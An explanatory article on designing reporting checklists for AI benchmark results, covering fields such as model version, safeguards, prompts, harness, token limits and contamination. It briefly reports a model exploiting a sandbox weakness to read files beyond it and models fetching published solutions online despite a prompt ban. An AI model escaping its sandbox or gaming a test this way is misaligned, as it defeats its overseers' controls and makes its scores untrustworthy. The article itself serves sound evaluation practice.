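# Reporting checklists for AI evaluation results: which fields to require and how to test whether a checklist separates well-reported from poorly reported sources

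## What a reporting checklist is for

A reporting checklist for AI evaluations is a list of the facts that authors should state when they publish a test result, so that readers can interpret it. Its entries, called fields, typically include the exact model version, the prompts and tools the model had, the scoring rule, and the number of test runs. Developers can use the checklist while writing up a test, and outsiders can score the finished write-up against it. Medical researchers have used such checklists since the 1990s. The practice is newer in AI, where two companies can still publish different scores for the same model on the same test without giving readers enough information to find out why.

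### One score and its gaps

In May 2026 Google released the language model Gemini 3.5 Flash with a model card, a document in which a developer describes a model and gives its test results. The results table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) has a row for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of expert-level questions from many disciplines. The new model scored 40.2%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41.4% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 46.9%. The only other information in the row is a note that the figures cover the full set of questions, including those with images.

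Is GPT-5.5 really slightly better at this exam? Nobody can tell from the row. Google keeps its methods in a companion document, Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026), which helps a little. There Google gives the name under which programmers call the model, and explains that Gemini scores count one attempt per question at default sampling settings. Figures for rival models come from the rivals' own reports unless Google names another source, such as a public leaderboard, and for many of the tests it does. About Humanity's Last Exam in particular, Google adds only that it computed the Gemini results itself. That leaves a good deal open:

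- Which setting of the model took the exam? Gemini 3.5 Flash has several thinking levels, which trade quality against cost and speed. Google shows the rival models at their highest level where it can, but does not give the level for its own.
- What prompt did the model get, and could it use tools such as web search? Two other rows in the table carry the label "No tools". This one has no label.
- Who or what graded the answers? Many of the questions call for a short written answer, so a person or another model has to decide whether it matches the key.
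- How many runs lie behind the figure? Google averaged several trials "for smaller benchmarks" and does not define small.

The same document has a much fuller entry for OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer through its screen. That entry lists five runs with one attempt in each, the public test environment, the screen resolution and a cap of 100 steps. The thin entry for the exam therefore does not reflect a general policy of omitting such details.

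Details like these can change a score by far more than the 1.2 points between Gemini and GPT-5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that the model scores 60.9% on Humanity's Last Exam without tools and 65.0% with them. On OSWorld 2.0, it scores 77.9 under a partial-credit rule and 41.7 under a strict one.

The widest gap of this sort concerns an earlier model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's safety filters blocked many science questions before they reached it, so testers had to either let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them or count each refusal as a failure. The testing firm Vals AI published both results for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, but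 scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures.

By contrast, Anthropic reports most of the conditions behind Fable 5.1's score of 52.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, a benchmark of 70 tasks from scientific research. The system card gives the number of trials per task (ten), the harness (the software through which the model acts, here Anthropic's Claude Code), the effort setting, the use of hidden tests for grading, and a standard error of roughly 4 points. Anthropic also explains that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and little from variation between runs, because a given model either almost always succeeds or almost always fails on two-thirds of the tasks.

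On its page for the Gemini 4 models, Google DeepMind lists the same Fable 5.1 on the same benchmark at 43.3%, with the tag "AA", apparently for the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The two companies' tables agree to the decimal on some other tests of this model, but here they differ by 9.3 points, more than twice the standard error. If both testers used all 70 tasks, the choice of tasks can't explain the gap. A different harness or effort setting seems a better guess, but Google's table lists neither, so it can't be checked there.

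### Where results appear and who reads them

Developers publish first-party results in model reports, also called model cards or system cards. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's index, has more than fifty entries, the newest from November 2026. The format is loose. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 runs to over 200 pages, while Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash would fit on a few. Google reserves the right to update its cards after publication, so anyone who scores one has to note the date. Developers also put results on product pages. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, for example, reports a score of 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools and refers readers to a system card for the method.

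Third-party reports come from testing firms, government institutes and academic groups. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists the output limit and effort setting the firm used. It adds that the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, drops from 85.02% to 79.03% if the 23 tasks (of 267) that involved an older model count as failures. Benchmark papers, written by the researchers who build a test, describe its construction and usually give the first scores. Leaderboards are running tables of many models' scores on one or more tests. Their operators tend to keep the conditions on a separate page, such as Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, which sets out the firm's prompting approach and sampling temperatures.

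Figures are copied from one of these places to another. In the Gemini 3.5 Flash table, Google took finance test results from Vals AI's leaderboard, knowledge-work test results from Artificial Analysis and reasoning test results from the ARC Prize Foundation, and copied many of the rest from competitors. One table can therefore mix first-party and third-party numbers from different set-ups, and a scorer must decide whether a missing detail counts against the organization that ran the test or the one that reprinted the number.

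The readers are just as mixed. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government's innovation department, lists policymakers, regulators, people in the AI industry and individual consumers. A hospital choosing a model needs to know whether the test resembled its own use. A regulator may care most about whether the safeguards were on, and a researcher needs enough detail to repeat the work. If a report leaves these details out, readers can rarely find them in another account of the same test. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results and found that only one party had reported anything for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs.

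### Reporting quality, evaluation quality and safety

Reporting quality is how fully and clearly a source describes what the testers did and found. Evaluation quality is how good the test was, for instance whether the questions measure the intended ability and whether the grading is correct. Safety is a property of the model. People easily confuse the three, since a thorough-looking report makes the test look sound and the model look safe. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, states that it covers only the reporting.

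A flawed test can still be well reported. Anthropic's system card gives Fable 5.1 an average score of 67.4% over five trials on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks. The benchmark's makers grade each task with hidden tests, often written with a single reference solution in mind. When Anthropic's staff read the failed attempts, they found valid solutions among them, some more rigorous than the task required. The DeepSWE entry includes the number of tasks, the number of trials and the fault, and a general note elsewhere in the card gives the effort setting. The number of affected tasks is missing, but readers can see that 67.4% probably understates the model's ability.

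In the opposite case, a test is better but is reported too unclearly for outsiders to follow. For its o3 model, OpenAI converted ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice benchmark about laboratory protocols, to open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues agree that such a change can improve a test, but they cite this one as an example of developers modifying a public benchmark without clearly explaining what they changed. A reader who knows the original benchmark cannot compare the new score with the old ones or judge whether the new questions work.

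A model's safety is also a separate matter from how well it is reported. Anthropic discloses in its system card that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, and that during outside testing it exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed environment for the test, to read files beyond it. Disclosing these facts makes the report better, even though they are unwelcome facts about the model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) reports a result of "+1.17pp" on an automated text safety test, a rise of 1.17 percentage points over the previous model on a scale where lower is better. The card omits the previous model's rate, the number of test items and the number of runs. Google adds that its staff reviewed the losses by hand and found them to be overwhelmingly false positives or minor. The model may well be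 safe, but the figure gives a reader very little evidence either way, since a rise from 0.5% to 1.67% would mean something quite different from a rise from 30% to 31.17%.

A checklist field should therefore give credit for reporting what was done, even if the practice itself was weak. A team that ran its test once and writes "one run" gets the point for run count, while a team that ran it ten times but leaves the number out does not. The weaker experiment gets the higher mark because the field measures only reporting. If authors lost points for admitting to a single run, they would have a reason not to mention it, and readers would lack the fact they need to discount the result. Judging the experiment is a separate task, which good reporting makes possible.

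Reporting quality can't always be separated from the amount of testing done. One item in STREAM covers results under alternative test conditions, which only a team that ran the extra tests can report. A checklist with many such items will partly measure how much work the testers did.

### Earlier checklists

In 1996 a group of trial specialists and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist for reports of randomised clinical trials, which their successors have revised several times. In machine learning, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019. These are short documents that accompany a trained model and break down its results by conditions of use and groups of people. At about the same time, Joelle Pineau and other conference organisers introduced a reproducibility checklist for submitted papers. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT and the reproducibility checklists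 as precedents for AI evaluation, and regard model cards as the most widely adopted effort so far. But a model card can have the expected headings without giving the information under them. Google's card for Gemini 3.5 Flash has headings for architecture, training data, hardware and known limitations, but under each one Google refers the reader to an earlier model's card. Reuel and colleagues are sceptical of forms that people must fill in by hand, because they say such forms duplicate effort and few teams have adopted them. Their own system extracts the information from existing records.

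### A guide for authors and an instrument for readers

McCaslin and colleagues intend their standard to help developers and evaluators structure a report, and to help third parties assess the finished report. A list of fields that works well for one of these uses may work badly for the other.

An author's guide is useful if it reminds a busy team to report something that readers need. Including an item that every team would have remembered anyway does no harm, so "name the model" can stay on the list. Broad wording does little harm either. ISED asks evaluators to outline their methodology, state the intent of the measurement and signal conflicts of interest, which is sound advice for someone writing a report.

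A checklist used to measure reporting quality should give sources different scores only when their reporting differs in quality. "Name the model" adds one point to every total, so it doesn't help distinguish between sources. "Outline the methodology" is open to dispute. For example, raters could disagree about whether Google's entry for Humanity's Last Exam passes, because a methods document exists but contains only one short sentence on the subject. To work as a measuring instrument, a checklist has to meet three requirements.

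A coder is a person or a model that reads a source and scores it. Two coders who work separately on the same source should give it much the same score. The Gemini card doesn't list sampling settings but links to them, so a coder who follows the link may score it differently from one who doesn't, unless the instructions say what counts as part of the source.

The scores also have to vary between reports. If every model report earns between 70 and 75 points out of 100, readers can't use the total to distinguish a careful report from a careless one, however well the coders agree.

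Finally, differences in score must reflect how well sources report their results. An informed reader should be able to work out from a high-scoring source what the testers did and how far to trust the number. Scores can also differ for other reasons, such as the type of test or the evaluators' caution. A multiple-choice exam without tools has no harness to describe, so it would lose points on a checklist with many questions about harnesses. ISED advises evaluators to hold back dangerous material, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and part of any test set that might leak into training data. A checklist that doesn't allow for this would rank a biology team that followed the advice below one that published everything.

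The hardest requirement to meet is that checklist scores reflect how well a source reports its results. A checklist can fail this requirement even if coders agree on the scores and the scores vary between sources. For example, coders would agree almost perfectly on the number of pages in a report, and page counts vary widely, but a ranking by length would not be evidence of reporting quality until someone had shown that readers learn more from longer reports.

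## Choosing which fields to require

A list of everything a good evaluation report could contain would be far too long to use. Reuel and colleagues collected 730 separate recommendations from 52 papers on AI evaluation. Drafting a checklist therefore mostly means choosing what to leave out, and four early decisions settle much of that: whose decision the checklist serves, what kind of evaluation it covers, what unit it scores, and which documents count.

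### Four decisions to take first

Which fields to require depends on the decision the reader has to make. *Eval Factsheets*, a documentation form from Meta (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes evaluations for developing a model, selecting one, deploying one and advancing research. Someone selecting a model wants comparable scores, so fields on software, effort settings and scoring rules matter most. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release also needs to know which score would have been cause for alarm. STREAM, the standard for chemical and biological tests, is for this second kind of reader. That explains why McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state how much time they had to interpret the results before release, which a buyer comparing two scores wouldn't need to know.

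The kind of evaluation comes next. An uplift study measures how much a model helps people with a task, often in a randomised trial, so its report has to describe the participants and the comparison group. A multiple-choice benchmark has neither. McCaslin and colleagues limit STREAM to benchmarks and warn that it isn't sufficient for uplift studies or for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them too. It presented draft guidance on benchmarks in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and a separate draft on uplift in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI", for super intelligence, is the US government's current term for AI.)

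Conditional fields can handle smaller differences between tests. STREAM has 28 criteria, but three apply only if people graded the answers and three only if a model did. Another three apply only if the developer used a human baseline (people's scores on the same test), and two only if it did not. This leaves 23 criteria for a test with human graders and a human baseline.

Scorers can apply a checklist to one evaluation, one document or one developer. Single evaluations are the safest default, because a scorer can average their scores into a mark for a document or a company but can't recover the separate scores from an average. Google's methods document, for example, has a full entry for OSWorld-Verified and a thin one for Humanity's Last Exam, so a single mark for the document would describe neither. McCaslin and colleagues apply most criteria to each evaluation separately and the five on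 overall interpretation once per report. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), a shared format and public database for results, uses a smaller unit, with one record per evaluation run. Scoring developers would answer a question that many people ask, but it requires a rule for choosing which of a company's reports to include.

Checklist designers also have to decide whether information in another document counts. Suppose a benchmark's paper includes human scores, and a developer reports its model's score without them. Under STREAM's single-document rule, the developer gets no credit for the baseline. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place so that none of it gets lost. Reuel and colleagues' system, Evaluation Cards, instead joins each score to a description of the benchmark drawn from its paper and other public records. The same result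 can therefore look badly documented under STREAM, which measures how well a document informs its readers, and well documented under Evaluation Cards, which measures how much information is public.

The single-document rule is easier to apply, since coders don't have to decide how many links to follow. But it suits leaderboards badly, because their methods are on a separate page and nearly every entry would fail nearly every field. A workable compromise is to define the source as only the document and any methods page it links to, and to list those pages by name and date before coding starts.

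### How four existing instruments got their fields

STREAM grew out of experience with real reports. One of its authors had already written a checklist for analysing companies' reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. McCaslin and colleagues describe how the three lead authors each extended that list separately, working from the shortcomings they had seen in recent model reports, and then merged their drafts. They had set four goals beforehand:

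- Authors should not be able to comply superficially.
- The standard should add little work to a rigorous evaluation.
- It should not call for hazardous disclosures.
- Independent reviewers should mostly reach similar conclusions.

Twenty-three outside experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the result. Five people also scored two model reports with a near-final version, and the team clarified the wording in response. The 28 criteria fall into six groups: threat relevance, test construction and grading, elicitation, model performance, baseline performance, and interpretation of results. Merging separate drafts gives some protection against one person's blind spots, but all three drafters began with the same older checklist and could easily have missed anything it lacked.

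Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards from the research literature. They registered their search plan in advance, found 748 candidate papers and kept the 52 that proposed evaluation practices or reporting standards. Two reviewers independently extracted and classified the 730 recommendations, with agreement statistics of at least 0.865 on a scale where 1 is perfect. These statistics measure agreement on sorting recommendations into types, so they are not evidence that two coders would agree when scoring a model report.

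The team grouped the recommendations into five categories: design, preparation, execution, lifecycle, and reporting and publication. It then left out of the form items that published documents seldom mention, such as pilot runs and mid-test changes. Interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy staff at nine organisations helped the team separate essential items from merely useful ones. (The number of interviewees is 10 in the paper's abstract but 12 in its introduction and methods section.) The interviews matter because a literature review can only show what researchers recommend, and a popular recommendation may still make little difference to a reader.

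For Every Eval Ever, Batzner and colleagues gathered structured comments from about 40 researchers and informal ones from about 110. They admitted a field if it met three conditions:

- At least one existing testing framework or published result already included it.
- Most contributors considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing the score.
- Contributors expected that others would be able to report it in future.

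Batzner and colleagues moved candidate fields that failed any of these conditions to a free-form section or dropped them. The first condition keeps the format realistic, but it also excludes facts that everybody omits, which may be the ones readers need. They also require very few fields, so that the database can accept older results with gaps. That reason doesn't apply to a scoring checklist, which is meant to count the gaps.

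Bordes and colleagues surveyed hundreds of existing evaluations in language, vision, speech and other fields, and turned the patterns they found into Eval Factsheets, a form with 27 questions, some mandatory and some recommended. The questions fall under five headings: context (who made the test and when), scope (what it measures), structure (its data), method (how it works) and alignment (how reliable, valid and robust it is). They tried the form on three well-known tests, including HumanEval, a test of programming. The form describes the test itself, whichever model is being evaluated, so it is a good source of fields on scoring rules but less useful for the conditions behind a particular score.

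STREAM is probably the best of the four to start from when building a scoring checklist, because people have tried its wording on actual reports. Someone adapting it for ordinary benchmarks would drop most of its threat-relevance fields, then search the longer Evaluation Cards framework for useful fields that STREAM omits.

### Official guidance

NIST released its benchmark guidance, AI 800-2, as an initial public draft on January 30, 2026, and took comments until March 31. It does not appear to have published a final version by early December. The draft is voluntary and has three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the reporting part as covering uncertainty, the sharing of details and data, and suitably qualified claims. Smith's *NIST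 Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026) reports that NIST's evaluation centre singled out internet access as an especially consequential choice, since a model may find the answers online. Internet access is therefore a candidate for a required field.

The Princeton researchers propose that evaluators also report how much the result on each task varies across runs and how rewording the prompts changes the score. They ran 14 models through more than 500 benchmark runs and argue that average accuracy doesn't show how a model fails. One model may always fail the same tasks, while another with equal accuracy fails different tasks each time. Users can work around consistent failures far more easily.

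NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was then called, also has a template for evaluation reports, which ISED recommends as an example. ISED expects such templates to spread but warns that rigid ones may encourage gaming. A scorer who borrows from a template has to add a rule for what counts as a complete entry.

*Best Practice* (2026) has the most detailed list of settings. It is a guide for third-party evaluators who run existing automated tests, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators document the sampling settings, the reasoning effort, the state of the safeguards, the number of trials and how they combine several attempts into one score. It also recommends naming the company that served the model, because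 providers can run the same model with different context lengths or levels of compression, which can materially change its abilities.

A checklist drafter has to adapt this guidance before using it, since "document" often means keeping a record for oneself. For example, the network wants evaluators to log every configuration they tried and to choose the final one using different questions from those used for the reported score. Coders can check whether a report states how the team chose its final configuration and on which questions, but they can't inspect a private log.

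None of STREAM's 28 criteria covers incidents, so fields for them need another source. According to Executive Gov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, three US agencies have issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. The practices cover incidents in which AI agents act without instruction in ways that undermine an operator's rules, controls or safeguards. This definition is narrower than many readers would expect, since it excludes harm that a model does while following instructions, but it is specific enough for a drafter to adapt.

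### A test for admitting a field

All these sources together supply far more candidates than a coder could score. Four questions help to thin them out:

- If a source left this out, could a reader draw a different conclusion from the result?
- Can a coder tell from the text whether the fact is there?
- Does the team already have the fact, or can it get it cheaply?
- Can the team publish it without helping someone to do harm or spoiling the test?

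One way to answer the question about conclusions is to imagine two plausible values for the missing fact and check whether they would lead a reader to different conclusions. The testing software easily passes this test. Batzner and colleagues cite two published scores for the model LLaMA 65B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, of 63.7 and 48.8, and the difference came from the software that ran the exam. The direction of the scale also passes, because 0.31 is a good score if it measures toxicity and a poor one if it measures the share of programming problems solved. If no plausible value would change any reader's conclusion, the field should be dropped, however often experts recommend it. The answer depends on the reader. For example, STREAM's field on the time allowed for interpretation passes for a regulator but fails for a buyer. The decision that the checklist is meant to support therefore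 has to be identified first.

A candidate field that coders can't check may only need better wording. While drafting STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues preferred specific questions, such as whether a report gives the question-writers' experience or whether someone independent reviewed the answer key. They avoided vague ones, such as whether the report describes how the developers made the test. However a field is worded, coders can confirm only that a statement is in the report, not that it is true.

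A field should take little work to report if the fact already exists when the test is over, as with the number of runs and the effort setting. McCaslin and colleagues wrote example answers for their criteria and found that a few sentences were enough for many of them. The Princeton proposal on reworded prompts would take more work because it calls for new experiments. Such a field can stay if "we did not test this" earns full marks, since readers then learn that the score's sensitivity to rewording is unknown.

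Transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, are a harder case. The Princeton University researchers found from them that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations by models in a simulated customer-service job, which the accuracy scores didn't reveal. So transcripts can change a reader's conclusion. The files also already exist, and coders can easily check for a link. But publishing transcripts could release dangerous instructions from a biology test, and would reveal the questions in a private benchmark. A field worded "State who can see the transcripts, and on what terms" keeps much of the value, and everyone can answer it safely.

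### Withheld details and attestations

For most sensitive facts, a checklist can likewise require a safer substitute that still helps the reader. ISED suggests substitutes for the three kinds of material it advises evaluators to withhold.

If the questions are hazardous, evaluators can describe how they wrote and validated the questions, and give invented examples. If the test involved breaking a model's safeguards, they can describe the data and set-up in general terms without giving the prompts. If publishing the questions could let them leak into training data, evaluators can keep a large share private and compare the model's scores on the public and private questions. A much higher score on the public ones would suggest that the model had already seen them.

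STREAM includes a redacted sample question that still lets readers judge roughly what the test demands. The pathogen and the genetic details are blacked out, but readers can see that the task calls for a step-by-step laboratory protocol, and a note places it at the 54th percentile of difficulty for the test.

When no safe substitute exists for a withheld detail, McCaslin and colleagues accept an attestation. The developer gives the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI safety institute, and confirms in its report that it has done so. The report also includes the independent party's statement about the detail, and it loses no points for the omission.

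Accepting an attestation in place of the published detail is reasonable for only some fields, because readers learn that someone has checked a fact but not the fact itself. A regulator who wants to know whether a test covers the right laboratory techniques may be satisfied with a competent outsider's judgment that it does. But if readers want to know whether a score rests on one run or ten, they need the number, and publishing it endangers nobody.

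In STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues flag the criteria where they expect hazards, but they also let developers use attestations for other criteria if they reasonably believe that disclosure would be against the public interest. This is too lenient for an instrument that measures reporting, since a company could treat an embarrassing detail as a sensitive one. Proprietary methods are the most likely to cause problems. McCaslin and colleagues don't want to force companies to disclose them, but a secret prompting technique may account for much of a score.

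A stricter rule would list in advance the fields for which an attestation counts, and would require the attestation to name the independent party, the detail it saw and what it concluded. A statement like "External experts reviewed our evaluations" would not count. Coders should record attested fields separately from reported ones, so that anyone who distrusts attestations can recalculate the totals without them.

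### Candidate fields

The candidate fields below suit a checklist for benchmark results that readers will use to compare models and judge their risks. A team can usually publish all of them, although it may have to describe some prompts in general terms.

| Group | What the source should state | What a reader can't judge without it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test conditions | Exact model version and provider | Whether the result applies to the model on offer | McCaslin and colleagues; International Network |
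| | Prompts, tools and internet access | Whether the model could look up the answers | McCaslin and colleagues; Smith, on NIST's draft |
| | Reasoning effort and sampling settings | Whether two scores reflect the same effort | International Network |
| | Safeguards on or off | Whether a low score means inability or refusal | McCaslin and colleagues; International Network |
| Scoring rules | Number and format of questions | How far luck or guessing could move the score | McCaslin and colleagues |
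| | Who or what graded, and any check on the grader | Whether the errors are the model's or the grader's | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
| | How several attempts became one score | Whether the model is usually right or was right once | International Network |
| Run counts | Number of runs | Whether the score could be a fluke | McCaslin and colleagues |
| | A measure of uncertainty | Whether a gap between two models is real | McCaslin and colleagues; ISED |
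| | Variation on each task across runs, or a note that there was one run | Whether the failures are predictable | Princeton University |
| Incident definitions | What counted as an incident | Whether "no incidents" reflects good conduct or a narrow definition | Executive Gov, on the US practices |
| | How the team searched for incidents | Whether anyone would have noticed one | International Network, on reviewing transcripts |

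## Fields for test conditions

Test conditions are the parts of an evaluation's set-up, apart from the questions and the marking, that can change a model's score. Nine fields cover the conditions that matter in most evaluations, and tests of agents need four more. The tables below give a minimum wording for each field, with one adequate and one inadequate example sentence. The examples and the model in them, Heron 2, are invented.

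### Model version and safeguards

A product name can cover several versions of a model, and developers sometimes test an earlier version than the one they release. McCaslin and colleagues warn that earlier versions are often less capable, so a reassuring score on a test of dangerous abilities may come from a model that nobody will use. They accept results from earlier versions, but for full credit the developer must estimate how far the tested version differs in ability from the released one, though a short description in words is enough. Outside testers usually can't make that estimate, so they should earn full marks for reporting the name under which they called the model and the date of the test.

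Safeguards can lower a score through refusals, as with Claude Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, but readers can't assume they always do. McCaslin and colleagues cite an OpenAI model card in which the version with safeguards scored higher on two chemical and biological tests, and suggest that training a model not to refuse may harm its performance. If the testers tried to get round the safeguards, how much effort they made also matters, because an afternoon's attempt is weaker evidence than six weeks' work.

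| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Name the exact version and state whether it is the released one | "We tested heron-2-0914, which is identical to the released model." | "We tested Heron 2." |
| Safeguards | List the active safeguards, any attempt to bypass them and the number of refusals | "Refusal training was active and output filters were off; the model refused 3 of 200 questions, and we did not try to bypass refusals." | "We tested the model with appropriate safeguards." |

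### Prompts, sampling settings and limits

The prompt field should also cover the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's question. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (2025) compared five ways of prompting six models on benchmarks from HELM, a widely used collection. Average accuracy was 6% higher under the best prompt, and the ranking of the models changed on five of seven benchmarks. The paper singled out only o3 Mini as fairly insensitive to the choice of prompt. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

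Newer models may be even less sensitive to prompting. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) tested eight models on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test, using either no special prompt, an instruction to act as an expert, or a fixed answer format. No model's score changed significantly, and the leading models stayed between 97% and 99%. Scores that high have little room to rise, so the finding may not carry over to harder tests. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026), however, also examines multiple-choice benchmarks and concludes that which model ranks first depends on a configuration choice that evaluators rarely report.

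Sampling settings, such as temperature, control how much chance enters into a model's choice of words. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to record and justify these settings. It also notes that, partly because of how providers batch requests, answers can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove chance. A source should therefore report the number of runs even at that setting. "Default settings" is an acceptable entry if the source names the provider and the date, since defaults differ and can change.

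Raising the limit on tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) can increase scores substantially on some benchmarks and barely change them on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran six models on five benchmarks in a single harness, with ten attempts at each task (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). On Humanity's Last Exam, raising the limit from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 points on average. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, raising it from 1 million to 10 million added 11.7 points on average, although they used only 12 problems. The spread around both averages was nearly as large as the averages. On HealthBench, a medical test, raising the limit from 16,000 tokens to 10 million added about 0.3 points.

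On programming tests, the measured gain from a larger token budget depends on where the comparison starts. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro between 16 million tokens, the top of the usual range, and 30 million. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of the same research, reports a gain of about 25% on SWE-Bench Pro and another programming benchmark because it starts from 1 million. A reader who knows only that the budget was "large" can't tell whether more tokens would have raised the score substantially.

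Token limits also affect forecasts. AISI estimates the longest cybersecurity tasks, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the best models can complete at least 80% of the time. The estimate is about 2 hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Its upward trend over the past year is about 60% steeper at the higher limit.

A source can also report the share of attempts that reached a limit. A bigger budget would probably have changed little if hardly any did, but if many did, the score is better read as a lower bound. In its report on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI separates runs of up to 10 million tokens from runs of up to 100 million, and adds that it would expect more compute to raise the scores further.

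| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Give or describe the prompt and any system prompt | "We used the benchmark's published prompt unchanged and no system prompt." | "We used standard prompts." |
| Sampling settings | Give the temperature and reasoning effort, or name the provider whose defaults applied | "We set temperature to 1.0 and reasoning effort to high." | "We used recommended settings." |
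| Limits | Give the limits on tokens, time and cost, or state that there were none | "Each attempt ended after 2 million tokens or 3 hours, with no cost limit; 6% reached a limit." | "The model had a generous budget." |

### Tools, harness and execution environment

Researchers disagree about how much the harness, which many call a scaffold, affects scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench Verified programming tasks, running each combination twice. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by only 2.5 to 5 points. However, the models were chosen to be close together on a leaderboard, and the harnesses were built to range from bare (no retries, no checks) to elaborate. Both choices tend to make the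 harness effect look large compared with the model effect.

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models on one benchmark, using three harnesses that programmers use in their work, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. No harness was best overall. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same harness.

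There were exceptions. With one Qwen model, the OpenCode harness scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses, probably because OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response hits the length limit. Of the 34 attempts that ended that way, 33 failed. With a DeepSeek model, OpenCode scored 14 points above one of the other harnesses on the hardest tasks.

Other results fall on both sides:

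- *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports on three models in three harnesses over 642 tasks. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the task 32%. But one model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.
- In *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of business tasks, ten models each ran in five harnesses. The gap between a model's best and worst harness was typically 8.6 points and at most 15.4. Some of that is chance, since the highest and lowest of five scores will always differ a little.
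- *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found a gap of 0.267 on a customer-service test, which sounds large but amounts to four tasks out of 15. Chance alone could account for about two.
- *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well different harnesses agree on the ranking of models. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement ran from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on another benchmark, although the lower figure is very uncertain.

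The harness seems to affect scores a lot for some pairings of model and benchmark and very little for others, and nobody can yet predict which. For that reason alone, a checklist should require the harness's name and version. The choice of harness may also change the cost of a run even when it doesn't change the score, which a buyer would want to know.

The computer an agent works on can also affect its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and varied only the computing resources. The model scored 6 points higher with no cap on resources than with the benchmark's recommended amounts strictly enforced. Up to three times those amounts, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and hardly changed the score. Beyond that, the model could succeed with methods that needed a lot of memory.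 The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points.

Anthropic recommends specifying the guaranteed memory and the memory level at which the system kills the task, because testers who enforce the same figure differently are running different tests. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

| Field | Minimum requirement | Adequate | Inadequate |
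|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, harness and environment | Name the tools, the harness with its version, and the computing resources | "The model used a command line through mini-SWE-agent 2.4.6, in a container with 4 GB of memory." | "The model had access to common tools." |

### Internet access, contamination and the evaluator

In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models could use the web. They fetched the published solution in 312 of 439 attempts, and 96% of those attempts passed, compared with 71% of attempts that never used the network. The two groups may have involved different tasks, which could also have affected the 25-point gap. Claude models fetched the solution in only 4 of 445 attempts. Internet access can therefore distort a comparison between models even if all of them had it.

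Liu and Han discarded these results and moved the restriction from the prompt to the network. The field should therefore record how the testers enforced a ban, since a model can ignore an instruction.

Contamination means that a model was exposed to the test questions or answers before the test, usually in training. Readers need to know whether the questions were public, whether they appeared before the model's training ended, and what check, if any, the testers made. Testers who state that they did not check should still earn the marks. The harness can also cause contamination, which a check on training data alone would miss. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* cites a finding that one of the official harnesses for the customer-service test loads worked examples that overlap with the test questions.

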